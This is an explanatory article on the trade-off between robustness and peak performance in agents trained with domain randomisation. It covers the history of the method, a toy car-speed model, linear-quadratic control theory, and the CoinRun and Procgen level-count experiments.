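# Robustness and peak performance in agents trained on narrow or randomised environments

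## Training in one environment and training in many

An agent's robustness is how well its score holds up when its environment changes, and its peak performance is the score it reaches in the one environment taken as standard. An agent can have high peak performance but low robustness. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network in a simulator to fly a small four-rotor racing drone around a figure-eight track. The drone passed through 46 gates in a twelve-second simulated flight, but the real drone passed through only five to seven before the flight failed.

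The simulator used one set of values for the drone's thrust, drag and motor response. The researchers had estimated these from manual flights, so they were roughly right, but the first network had trained only on those values. When the researchers varied them at random by 10 to 30 per cent during training, the resulting networks flew the real track lap after lap, but they were slower than the first network in the simulator.

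The first network was trained narrowly, meaning in one environment or a small fixed set of them. The later networks were trained with domain randomisation, which draws new environment parameters at random for each training episode.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action from what it has observed. The drone's policy is a small neural network that takes in 20 numbers (position, speed, tilt, rotor speeds and the location of the next gate) and outputs four motor commands. An episode is one attempt at the task. Here it lasts twelve seconds, or less if the drone crashes or flies past a gate.

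At every time step the simulator also computes a reward, a number for how well the attempt is going. Ferede and colleagues rewarded progress towards the next gate, subtracted a small penalty for fast rotation and set the reward to −10 for a collision. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a policy to raise its total reward. It runs the current policy, changes the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely, and repeats. The drone's policy was trained for 100 million time steps.

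That loop doesn't test the policy outside the simulator, so behaviour that earns reward only because the simulated physics is wrong gets reinforced like any other. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, gives friction as an example. Simulators often underestimate it, and a policy trained in such a simulator may then send motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

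### Scoring a policy

Let x be one complete set of values for the environment parameters, such as mass, friction and track. J(p, x) is the score of policy p in environment x, meaning the total reward p collects in an episode, averaged over many episodes because starting positions and chance events differ. Many papers also discount later rewards slightly, but this does not affect anything below. The notation is close to standard; Muratore and colleagues write J(θ, ξ) for the same quantity, where θ is the policy and ξ is the environment.

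One setting, x0, serves as the nominal environment. Write D for the training distribution, that is, the range of environments met in training and how often each occurs. Then:

- Peak performance is J(p, x0).
- Average performance is E[J(p, x)], the expected score when x comes from D. Domain randomisation in its plain form maximises this quantity.
- Worst-case performance is min J(p, x), the lowest score over some stated set of environments.
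- The price of robustness is J(p_narrow, x0) − J(p_varied, x0), the nominal score of the narrowly trained policy minus the nominal score of the policy trained on variation.

Take a walking robot and three floors, with invented scores. The second policy trained on all three floors equally often.

| Policy | Slippery floor | Nominal floor | Rough floor | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
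| Narrowly trained | 60 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Trained on variation | 85 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

The robust policy scores 10 points lower than the narrow one on the nominal floor. Whether its robustness justifies that loss depends on where the robot will walk. If the robot spends 95 per cent of its time on the nominal floor and splits the rest evenly among the other conditions, the narrow policy averages 97 and the robust one just under 90. A different split would change these averages even if the policies stayed the same, so an average means little unless the distribution behind it is known. Worst-case scores similarly depend on which conditions are included. Adding a sheet of ice on which no policy can walk would lower both worst cases to the same score, which would then be useless for comparing the policies. The term brittleness therefore covers only large losses after changes that leave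 the task solvable.

The price of robustness is also easy to confuse with the generalisation gap, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines as performance in the training environments minus performance in the test environments ("zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training in the test environments). The gap compares one policy's performance in different environments, while the price of robustness compares two policies in the same environment. A policy that does equally badly everywhere has a generalisation gap of zero, but its price of robustness may be very high.

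The notation fits less well when the test environment is the physical world, because x can only vary things for which the simulator has a parameter. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that if the simulator leaves out the way a cable twists, no value of x can represent it. Randomising a simulator is therefore something of a bet that a policy trained in many slightly wrong simulators will also work in a world that matches none of them.

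### Where domain randomisation came from

Training agents in randomised simulations is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace it to Jakobi and others, who in 1995 added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and actuators. Jakobi's group achieved what was arguably the first transfer of a learned controller from simulation to a real robot. The modern version varies the simulator's parameters, and three papers from 2016 and 2017 did much to establish it.

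Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a quadrotor to avoid collisions using only images of simulated hallways whose textures, lighting and furniture placement changed at random. It then flew through real buildings using a single camera. It sometimes hit things, but less often than the methods they compared it with.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, explicitly hypothesised this idea, proposing that a model trained with enough variability in simulation will treat the real world as one more variation. They tested it on an object detector, which is only one component of an agent. After training on crude rendered images with random colours and patterns, the detector located real objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. That was accurate enough for a robot arm to grasp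 objects in clutter.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomised the physics of the simulation rather than its appearance. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. Each training episode used new values for physical properties such as the mass of the arm's links, the damping of its joints and the friction of the puck. Including sensor noise and control delays, 95 parameters varied. On the real arm, the best policy succeeded in 89 per cent of 28 trials, while a policy trained without randomisation failed in all 10 of its trials.

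That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of randomisation, since the best policy also had a memory of earlier steps and the failed one had none. Of two memoryless networks, the one trained with randomisation scored 67 per cent in the real world and the one trained without it scored zero, which is still a large difference. The experiment cannot show how much, if at all, robustness reduces peak performance, because Peng and colleagues ran all their simulated tests on randomised physics and did not score either policy in a nominal simulator.

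The method is still routinely used on robots and has spread to language models. A language model acts as an agent by writing text. Given an instruction, it writes some reasoning and then an action, often a call to a tool such as a search engine, and it reads the tool's result as text before its next action. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large general body of text. Reinforcement fine-tuning lets the model attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed.

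Narrow training is also the usual case for LLM agents. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe that most evaluations train and test these agents in the same environment, such as one simulated web shop. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) borrow the remedy from robotics, replacing sensor noise with typing errors and reworded requests, and faulty motors with tools that fail.

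### What can vary

The environment parameters that researchers randomise fall into five rough kinds.

- Physics. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) trains a four-legged robot's controller under varying trunk mass, gravity, ground friction and motor strength, with shoves of up to 0.3 metres per second.
- Appearance. *SimVLA* (2026), which trains a model to turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, rotates the camera by up to 5 degrees either way and changes the lighting.
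- Observations, where the world stays as it was and only the agent's information about it changes. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) inserts small amounts of text with no bearing on the goal into what a language-model agent reads.
- Layout. Sadeghi and Levine drew up twelve hallway floor plans, trained on nine and kept three as held-out environments. In a video game the equivalent is a new level.
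- Tools and their error messages. Zhou and colleagues reword tool descriptions, add a decoy tool with the same name as the right one, or answer the agent's first call with a notice that the tool has timed out.

A single change can belong to more than one kind. For example, moving a camera changes how a scene looks and also what information the agent has, since an object may now be out of view.

Designers must also choose how often to draw new values. Peng and colleagues kept masses and friction fixed within an episode, as they would be for a real puck, and redrew the sensor noise at every step. Muratore and colleagues report that drawing once per episode is the most common practice for physical parameters, though it has no rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing physical parameters at every step makes the scores far noisier and usually requires rebuilding the simulation each time.

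### Three different costs

The complaint that domain randomisation "costs performance" can refer to three separate things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Strictly speaking, the "price of robustness" is how much worse the policy trained on variation still scores in x0 than the narrow policy once further training no longer helps it. This loss can occur because a single policy has to act in environments that call for different actions, but it is not inevitable. Zhou and colleagues found no detectable loss on unperturbed tasks when they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on perturbed ones.

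*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) gives the clearest figures for the extra experience and computing time needed to reach a given score with randomisation. Its task was to make a robot hand turn a block to a requested position. Without randomisation, the policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience, or 1.5 hours on the team's computers. With full randomisation, it needed about 100 years of experience and 50 hours to perform equally well. Each policy was scored in its own training simulator, so these figures do not show whether randomisation lowers performance in x0. Faster simulators make the extra training more manageable but do not eliminate it. For a later robot hand, *DeXtreme* (2022) reports about 24 hours of training with hand-set randomisation.

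When every policy gets the same amount of training, it is hard to tell whether a randomised policy scores lower because it needs more training or because handling many environments limits how well it can do in any one. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, trained policies to control a simulated pendulum whose true mass and length were hidden from the learner. A policy trained across the whole plausible range of both parameters scored −749 on the hidden pendulum, while one trained only at values estimated from 50 measured runs scored −337, where closer to zero is better. They suggest that a policy which must handle every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one, and that may well be right. But all the policies had the same 75,000 training steps, and Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge that a wide range may need more. Some of the gap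 of roughly 410 points could therefore disappear with further training. The drone experiment has the same ambiguity, since every network in it had 100 million steps. Separating the two explanations requires training the randomised policy until its nominal score stops rising, which few experiments do.

Randomised environments also take engineering work, which learning curves don't show. Someone has to build the variation and check that every sampled environment makes sense. Muratore and colleagues give the example of a simulated stack of cubes. If the program changes each cube's size without moving it, the cubes separate or overlap, so the program has to reposition the whole stack as well. Objects must also work physically. In an example from *Physical AI*, a cabinet with a misplaced hinge adds visual variety but gives a robot nothing to practise on.

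But randomisation can save work elsewhere. Tobin and colleagues used a fast, unrealistic renderer and skipped precise camera calibration, because the random draws covered the errors. How much work randomisation adds or saves depends on the kind of variation. Zhou and colleagues could add reworded descriptions and decoy tools directly to a stored file of training examples. A time-out, however, happens only while a tool is running, so training on time-outs would have required a purpose-built environment that returns errors and lets the model try again. They used such errors only for testing.

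## Why coping with variation can lower the best score

A policy trained on variation loses nominal score when the best behaviour across the training distribution differs from the best behaviour in x0. A made-up example, small enough to solve by hand, shows when this happens.

### A car on an uncertain road

A car must choose a speed v before driving one lap. It scores v if v is no higher than the road's grip limit g; otherwise it slides off and scores 0. In the nominal environment g is 10, so narrow training gives v = 10 and a score of 10, the best possible there.

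Now suppose g changes from episode to episode, with all values from 8 to 12 equally likely. At v = 10 the car slides off half the time and averages only 5. At any speed from 8 to 12 it stays on the road with probability (12 − v)/4, so it averages v(12 − v)/4, which falls as v rises. Below 8 it never slides off, so going faster raises its score. The best fixed speed is therefore 8, which gives an average score of 8. On the nominal road this policy scores 8 and the specialist scores 10, so the robust policy's score is 20 per cent lower.

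Further training would not recover those two points, because v = 8 is already the exact optimum of the average that domain randomisation maximises. Changing the problem can recover them:

| Version of the problem | Best policy | Score at g = 10 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| g from 8 to 12, one fixed speed | v = 8 | 8 of 10 | 20% |
| g from 9 to 11 | v = 9 | 9 of 10 | 10% |
| g from 10 to 14 | v = 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
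| g from 8 to 12, but the score is 10 minus the distance between v and g | v = 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| g from 8 to 12, and the car has a grip sensor | v = g | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Ten laps at one g, which a safe first lap reveals | 8, then g | 98 of 100 | 2% |
| Ten laps, with a new g on every lap | v = 8 | 80 of 100 | 20% |

Variation in grip can lower the best score because each value of g has its own best speed and the car can use only one. If the roads differed only in colour, 10 would be the right speed on all of them, and a fully trained policy would lose nothing from having trained on every colour.

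However, that disagreement alone does not lower the best score. When the score is 10 minus the distance between v and g, each road still has its own best speed, but driving one unit too fast loses as many points as driving one unit too slowly. The best compromise is the middle of the range, which is also the nominal value. In the original problem, driving one unit too slowly loses 1 point and driving even slightly too fast loses all of them, so the best policy is to drive at the safe end of the range. Errors are this unequal in many physical tasks. For example, a walking robot loses a little time if it steps too cautiously but falls over if it steps too boldly.

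Where x0 lies in the range matters for the same reason. Varying grip from 10 to 14 leaves the best score unchanged because all the variation is on the easy side, but it also doesn't prepare the agent for slippery roads.

The rest of the loss occurs because the car cannot measure g. With a grip sensor, it would drive at g on every road and lose nothing. Without one, it can still learn g by driving if g stays the same for a while. If a first lap at 8 is enough to determine the grip, the car scores 8 + 9 × 10 = 98 over ten laps at g = 10, against 100 for the specialist. Over a hundred laps, the same two-point loss would be 0.2 per cent. This may be part of why Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing policy did better with a memory than without one. If g changes on every lap, though, the last lap gives no information about the next one, and the loss is 20 per cent again. Redrawing friction at every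 time step therefore removes information that a policy with memory could have used.

Widening the range increases the loss in peak score only up to a point. When g lies within w of 10, the best speed is 10 − w for any w up to 10/3, where the loss reaches 33 per cent. With w = 5, so that g runs from 5 to 15, the best speed is 7.5 and the loss falls to 25 per cent. The car slides off a quarter of the roads, because slowing down enough to stay on them would lower the score too much on the others. Training for the worst case would give v = 5 instead. A smaller loss can thus mean that the policy no longer copes with the hardest environments.

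### Limits of the network and of the training run

The car example assumes that training finds the best policy. In practice, the network may be unable to represent a good compromise, or training may stop before finding it.

The clearest examples come from linear-quadratic control, a standard test problem in control engineering. The next state of the system is a linear function of its current state and of the controller's push, and the cost adds up the squares of both, so lower scores are better. "LQR", for linear-quadratic regulator, is the usual name for the best controller. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a case in which a controller without memory cannot cope at all. Let s be a quantity to hold near zero, u the push, and

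s(t+1) = a·s(t) + u(t), where a is either 1.1 or −1.1.

Without control, s grows in magnitude by 10 per cent per step, and it also changes sign each time if a is negative. A memoryless linear controller sets u = k·s, which stabilises the system only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. So k must lie between −2.1 and −0.1 for a = 1.1 and between 0.1 and 2.1 for a = −1.1, and no single k works for both. The controller u(t) = −0.21·s(t−1), which uses the previous value of s, stabilises both systems, but s eventually shrinks by only about 15 per cent per step. A specialist for a = 1.1 can set k = −1.1 and cancel s in one step.

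A controller can need more memory to handle more varied systems. When Fujinami and colleagues sampled pendulums with masses and lengths from 0.5 to 5, the control cost fell substantially only once the controller could use the five most recent states. But a more flexible controller is harder to train. On another pair of systems, a more general type of controller was unstable in training and ended with a higher cost than the simple one.

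Linear controllers also fail in some cases, however long their memory, such as when pushing left moves s left in some versions of the system and right in others. A nonlinear policy could presumably push once, measure how s moved and choose its later pushes accordingly. These systems are too small to indicate how large a deep network should be, but they show that whether a compromise exists can depend on the form of the policy.

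A short training run causes a loss that looks similar, but more training would remove it. Random environments make scores noisy, so a learner needs more attempts to tell which of two policies is better. On the fixed road, one lap at speed 8 and one at 9 are enough to show which is better. When g varies from 8 to 12, a lap at 9 scores 9 three times in four and 0 otherwise, for an average of 6.75. The learner needs about 39 laps at that speed before the typical error in its estimate falls to half the 1.25-point gap between the two speeds' average scores. Distinguishing 8.1 from 8 just as reliably takes about 600 laps.

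Even with unlimited time, training may not reach the optimum. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that repeatedly adjusting a controller in small steps that reduce the average cost leads to the best controller for a sample of linear systems, provided that the systems are similar enough. This condition is extremely strict, because even in the most favourable case the matrices describing any two systems may differ by no more than two millionths. They expect that others can loosen it, and in their simulations training failed only when no single controller could stabilise all the systems.

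That proof uses a fixed sample of systems, whereas domain randomisation normally keeps drawing new ones. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) proved in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* that drawing new systems at every step also leads to the global optimum, given suitable training settings. The resulting controllers performed better and varied less between runs than those trained on a fixed sample.

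### How much memory can recover

The ten-lap car loses the same two points at g = 10 however long it drives. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) worked out when something similar holds in general. They model domain randomisation as a latent Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard formal description of a task, consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The latent version has several such processes with the same states and actions, and one is chosen at random at the start of each episode. The agent acts in it for H steps without being told which it is, but its policy may use everything it has observed so far in the episode.

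Let x* be the real environment, p* the best possible policy for x*, and p the policy with the highest average score over the randomised set. Chen and colleagues bound

Gap(p) = J(p*, x*) − J(p, x*).

The sim-to-real gap here is the performance an agent loses in the nominal environment, in this case the real world, by being robust. The agent can lose at most one point per step, so the largest possible loss is H, the number of steps.

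| Conditions | Loss over H steps |
|---|---|
| Finitely many environments, clearly separated, with every mistake reversible | At most of order (log H)³ |
| Finitely many environments, possibly almost alike, with every mistake reversible | At most of order √H, up to log factors |
| The hardest sets with reversible mistakes, for any policy | At least of order √H |
| Some sets in which a mistake can be permanent | At least of order H |

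"Reversible" means that the agent can get from any state to any other within D steps on average, for some fixed D. "Clearly separated" means that for any two environments, there is a state and an action after which their next-state probabilities differ by at least a fixed amount δ. If the loss is of order √H, the average loss per step falls by a factor of ten each time episodes become a hundred times longer, whereas a loss of order H means that the loss per step never shrinks.

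In their proof for separated environments, Chen and colleagues construct a simple strategy instead of working out what the optimal policy does. The agent goes to a state where two candidate environments behave differently, tries the action that reveals the difference enough times to discard one of them, and repeats this until one candidate remains. It then acts as a specialist for that environment.

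Suppose this strategy loses at most C in each of M environments. The policy that is optimal on average does at least as well on average, so its average loss is also at most C. No loss can be negative, because no policy can beat the best specialist in an environment, so the loss in any single environment is at most M × C.

The same reasoning suggests a test that takes fairly little compute and can be run before training a generalist. Researchers can train specialists at a few points of the intended range, including the extremes, and run each one in all the others' environments and in x0. If one specialist loses little in any of them, it is already a good compromise. If they all fail in each other's environments, researchers can check whether an agent could tell the environments apart early in an episode without doing anything irreversible. If it can't, a generalist will probably perform substantially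 worse than the specialists do in their own environments.

The √H loss is unavoidable when environments are nearly alike. For example, an agent might face M slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often than the rest, and which one it is depends on the environment. By the time the agent has found the right machine, it has spent much of the episode on the wrong ones.

The case with permanent mistakes is worse. In Chen and colleagues' example, the agent first chooses among M options, each leading somewhere it can never leave. Only one leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and nothing beforehand indicates which. A specialist collects almost H points. The generalist has to guess, and is wrong with probability 1 − 1/M. Memory doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing useful until after it has chosen.

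Chen and colleagues state that the worst-case loss of a policy without memory grows at least as fast as H, because such a policy cannot identify its environment. They say this in a remark on the √H result and do not prove it as a separate theorem. The fixed-speed car illustrates the claim, since it loses 2 points on every lap at g = 10.

The policy with the best average score can do poorly in a rare environment even when the agent has a memory and every mistake is reversible. In another of Chen and colleagues' constructions, a safe action always earns 1/2 per step. A second action earns less than 1/4 in every environment except one, where it earns 1. Suppose there are H = 100 steps and 405 equally likely environments. Trying the second action once loses more than 1/4 of a point in each of 404 environments, or over 101 points in total, and gains at most 50 points in the special one. The policy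 with the best average therefore never tries it, and earns only 50 of a possible 100 points if the real world is the special environment.

When parameters vary continuously, as friction does, Chen and colleagues again obtain a bound of order √H. The bound assumes that similar environments give the policy similar scores, and its main term is inversely proportional to the probability that a random draw lands close to the real environment. If a designer widens the ranges until realistic settings become ten times rarer, that term becomes ten times larger.

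All these results describe how losses grow, and the constants can be huge. With every constant set to 1, (log H)³ is smaller than √H only in episodes of more than about 24 million steps. The bound for separated environments also contains the factor M³/δ⁴, which is ten million for ten environments and δ = 0.1, though Chen and colleagues say the bound may not be tight. The theory helps identify which kinds of task are likely to involve a lasting loss in performance, but we can't use it to calculate the percentage lost.

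### How hard the system is to steer

An agent may know exactly which system it is controlling and still pay for robustness, because it has to guard against disturbances. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, derived bounds on that price for systems of the form

s(t+1) = A·s(t) + B·u(t) + w(t) + d(t).

Here the state s is a list of numbers, such as position and speed, and the matrices A and B describe how the system responds. The term w is random noise, and d is a push that an imagined adversary chooses to do the most damage. In the nominal environment d is zero. Domain randomisation is slightly different because it redraws A and B. But when there is no noise, the worst push is a fixed matrix times the state the system would otherwise have reached, so it has the same effect as a change in A and B.

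The robust controller's extra cost in the nominal environment grows roughly with the square of the difference between its settings and those of the nominal controller. A small amount of robustness is therefore very cheap. For sufficiently large γ, and leaving out the system's other properties, Lee and colleagues proved that

- the extra cost is at most of order σ²/(γ⁴ν), and
- the extra cost is at least of order σ²η²/γ⁴.

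σ² is the variance of the noise, and γ sets how heavily the adversary pays for pushing. A larger γ means a weaker adversary, and doubling it divides both expressions by 16. The quantities ν and η depend on the system.

ν measures controllability, the ability to drive a system into any desired state by choosing its inputs. Some directions are easier to reach than others, and ν measures how far a fixed amount of input effort can move the state in the hardest direction. Formally it is the smallest singular value of the controllability gramian, the matrix obtained by adding up A^t·B·Bᵀ·(A^t)ᵀ over the time steps t.

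In one example, a controller can change only the speed of a cart. The cart's position changes by ρ times its speed at each step, so the controller has little influence over the position when ρ is small. The gramian for two steps of input has rows (ρ², ρ) and (ρ, 2), and its smallest singular value rises from about 0.04 at ρ = 0.3 to about 0.49 at ρ = 1.2. When Lee and colleagues raised ρ over this range in simulation, the difference in cost between the nominal and robust controllers shrank steadily.

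The rough intuition is that if the controller can easily move the system in every direction, it can wait for a push and then correct it, so the robust and nominal controllers act almost alike. If one direction is hard to control, a push in that direction has lasting effects. The robust controller then has to guard against such pushes all the time, even in the nominal environment, where none come.

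η, on the other hand, measures how strongly disturbances can move the system while the nominal controller is running. Where it is large, the robust controller cannot avoid a large extra cost. The price can also be small on a realistic system. In a simplified simulation of a Boeing 747's flight controls, the robust controller performed about as well as the nominal one under ordinary noise and better when the average disturbance drifted.

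A follow-up paper, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), adds the case where the controller does not see the full state. Poor observability, meaning that measurements reveal little about the state, also makes the trade-off worse and compounds the effect of poor controllability. One of the simulations balances a pole using a camera fixed on a point along it. The lower the point, the less the camera reveals about the pole's motion and the more nominal performance the controller loses by being robust.

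As with Chen and colleagues' results, the formulas predict trends better than amounts. In a one-dimensional estimation problem, Lee and colleagues found that their lower bound closely tracked the true loss in performance, while their upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high. They proved their bounds on controller cost for an adversary that is penalised for each push, and only conjecture that similar bounds hold for an adversary with a fixed budget.

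### Choosing a controller from limited measurements

The range of variation often reflects what engineers have failed to measure. They run experiments on the real system, estimate its parameters and must then decide how far to trust the estimate. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of using such an estimate to control an unknown linear system. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact and builds the best controller for it, which amounts to narrow training after system identification. Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over a region around the estimate. Robust control minimises the worst shortfall in that region, where the shortfall is measured against the best controller for each system.

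A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows how certainty equivalence can fail. The true system multiplies its state by 1.05 at each step, but the estimate is 1.01. The best controller for the estimate subtracts 0.0424 times the state. On the estimated system this leaves a factor of 0.968, so the state shrinks. On the real system it leaves 1.008, so the state grows without limit and the cost is infinite. Overestimating the factor by the same amount would only have wasted some effort so, as with the grip limit, an error in one direction does far more harm than an error in the other.

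With N experiments, the three methods' excess costs over the best controller for the true system have the following leading terms, up to constant factors:

| Method | Leading term | Experiments needed before it works |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(H·F⁻¹)/N | Most |
| Domain randomisation | tr(H·F⁻¹)/N | In between (conjectured) |
| Robust control | d·‖H·F⁻¹‖/N | Often fewest |

F measures how much each experiment reveals about the parameters, H measures how much errors in the parameters raise the cost, and d is the number of unknown parameters. The trace, tr, adds up the contributions of all the parameters. Robust control's term instead multiplies the largest contribution by d, as if every parameter contributed that much. Suppose there are 18 parameters, one contributing 1 and the others 0.01 each. The trace is then 1.17 and robust control's term is 18, about fifteen times as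 large.

Fujinami and colleagues proved the upper bounds for domain randomisation and robust control, and earlier work had shown that no method can improve on the rate in the first two rows. So, given enough data, domain randomisation is worse than trusting the estimate by at most a constant factor. It is still a conjecture that robust control is less efficient, because nobody has proved a matching lower bound for it.

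The ranking of the three methods by how much data they need is only partly proved. Fujinami and colleagues showed that fewer experiments can suffice for robust control than for certainty equivalence, and on many systems far fewer. They conjecture that domain randomisation needs a number between the two, but the number they proved sufficient for it is larger than the one for certainty equivalence.

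Their simulations support the conjecture. Domain randomisation and robust control both stabilised a slightly unstable system with three state variables, over 500 repetitions, using fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed. With more data, domain randomisation performed better than robust control and as well as certainty equivalence. Domain randomisation also performed better than certainty equivalence on a simulated nonlinear pendulum when data were scarce, and the two improved at the same rate as data increased. Hardware tests provide some further evidence. In their paper on policy gradients, Fujinami and colleagues balanced a real rotary pendulum using rough parameter estimates, and the randomised controller succeeded more often than the one that treated the estimates as exact.

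Domain randomisation achieves this rate only if its range shrinks as data accumulate. The bound on its excess cost contains the term 2·tr(V·H), where V describes the spread of the randomised parameters. Doubling every range quadruples that term, and if the ranges stay fixed, more measurement does not remove it. An engineer who keeps the original wide ranges after measuring the system carefully may therefore lose performance by guarding against possibilities that the measurements have already ruled out.

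### Assumptions that fail for deep networks

Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the best average score, which nobody can guarantee for deep networks. The convergence proofs cover linear controllers, and even for these, *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) proves a global rate of convergence only under an extra condition, roughly that the cost has no flat spots away from its minimum. It leaves nonlinear systems to future work.

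Imperfect training can make this loss in score larger or smaller. In theory, a policy trained on variation can never outscore the specialist in the nominal environment x0, because the specialist is defined as the best possible policy there. In practice, the specialist is whatever policy a narrow training run finds. If that run gets stuck on a mediocre policy, one trained on variation may beat it even in x0. On the other hand, a network with memory may never learn to use it to identify its environment, and it then loses score that it could in theory have kept.

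The theories also assume that the real environment is one the model can represent. Chen and colleagues assume it belongs to the randomised set, and Fujinami and colleagues assume the real system is linear. Neither assumption holds for a robot whose simulator leaves out how a cable twists. Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge that much of domain randomisation's success in robotics comes from tolerating wrong models, and they leave that case open.

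Many tasks also aren't reversible. A drone that crashes cannot try again within the episode, so the √H bound doesn't apply to it. Its designers need to ask whether, like the safe first lap, there is a way for it to learn about its environment that would be harmless in any environment it might face.

Finally, performance under a quadratic cost doesn't drop suddenly as long as the controller keeps the system stable. Small errors add very little to the cost, so in linear-quadratic control a little robustness barely lowers the best score. Robots that can lose their footing, and tasks that an agent either passes or fails, are more like the car at its grip limit. In these cases the loss in peak performance can grow in direct proportion to the width of the range, so even modest randomisation may lower the best score noticeably.

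## How many different training levels an agent needs

Video game levels differ in layout rather than along a scale like friction or mass, so a designer has to choose how many levels to train on instead of how wide a range. Most of the evidence comes from games with procedural generation, which *DiscoGen* (2026) describes as creating levels automatically from rules instead of designing each one by hand. The program starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. A researcher can therefore train an agent on N seeds and test it on others, knowing that both sets of levels come from the same distribution.

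The generalisation gap is the difference between the agent's average scores on its training levels and on unseen levels. The same experiments can also be used to estimate how much peak performance is lost by training for robustness. Levels from one generator are equally hard on average, so a widely trained agent's score on unseen levels estimates how well it would do on a narrowly trained agent's training levels. Subtracting that score from the narrow agent's own training score gives the estimated loss.

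### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure the gap. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills it, and the coin is the only reward.

The researchers trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Others had an unlimited supply and saw about two million levels each. Every agent played for 256 million time steps, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment five times with new training sets. They compared two image-processing networks, a simple one with three convolutional layers and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. Scores are percentages of levels solved.

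| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
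| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both the three-layer network and the deeper one solved nearly all of their training levels but only two thirds of unseen levels, a gap of 33 points. With 4,000 training levels, the gap was less than 2 points for the deeper network and 12 points for the three-layer network. Of the 21 points by which the three-layer network's gap shrank, 9 came from a lower success rate on the training levels.

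Training on unlimited levels therefore lowered performance by about 9 points for the three-layer network and about 1 for the deeper one. In principle, there was little reason for any loss. The agent sees the part of the level around it, so it seldom has to choose one action for two levels that need different ones, as the car without a grip sensor did. Cobbe and colleagues report that, with enough levels and training, their algorithms learn a near-optimal policy for all of CoinRun. The 9-point loss was thus probably due to the limits of the simple network or of the training run. We can't tell which from this experiment, because every agent had the same number of steps.

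The number of levels needed also depends on the training method. With 500 levels, the deeper network did better on unseen levels when the researchers covered random parts of the image with coloured rectangles or penalised large weights. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than either.

### When more levels raise the training score

In two other games from the same paper, the score on the training levels eventually rose with N. CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins around a larger level, and RandomMazes puts the agent in a maze where it can see only the nearest cells. The agents in both games used the deeper network with an added memory.

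| Game | Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun-Platforms | 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| RandomMazes | 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| RandomMazes | 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| RandomMazes | Unlimited | 98.8 | 99.4 |

Here robustness did not come at the expense of the training score. The agent trained on unlimited levels had a higher training score than the one trained on the fewest, by about 2 points in CoinRun-Platforms and 7 in the mazes (where the smallest training set already had 1,000 levels). In CoinRun-Platforms, the training score was lowest with a moderate number of levels. Perhaps 1,600 levels are too many to memorise in the time allowed and too few to teach skills that work everywhere.

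In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on Procgen, a collection of 16 procedurally generated games that includes CoinRun. They trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels from each game. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding more levels also raised the training score.

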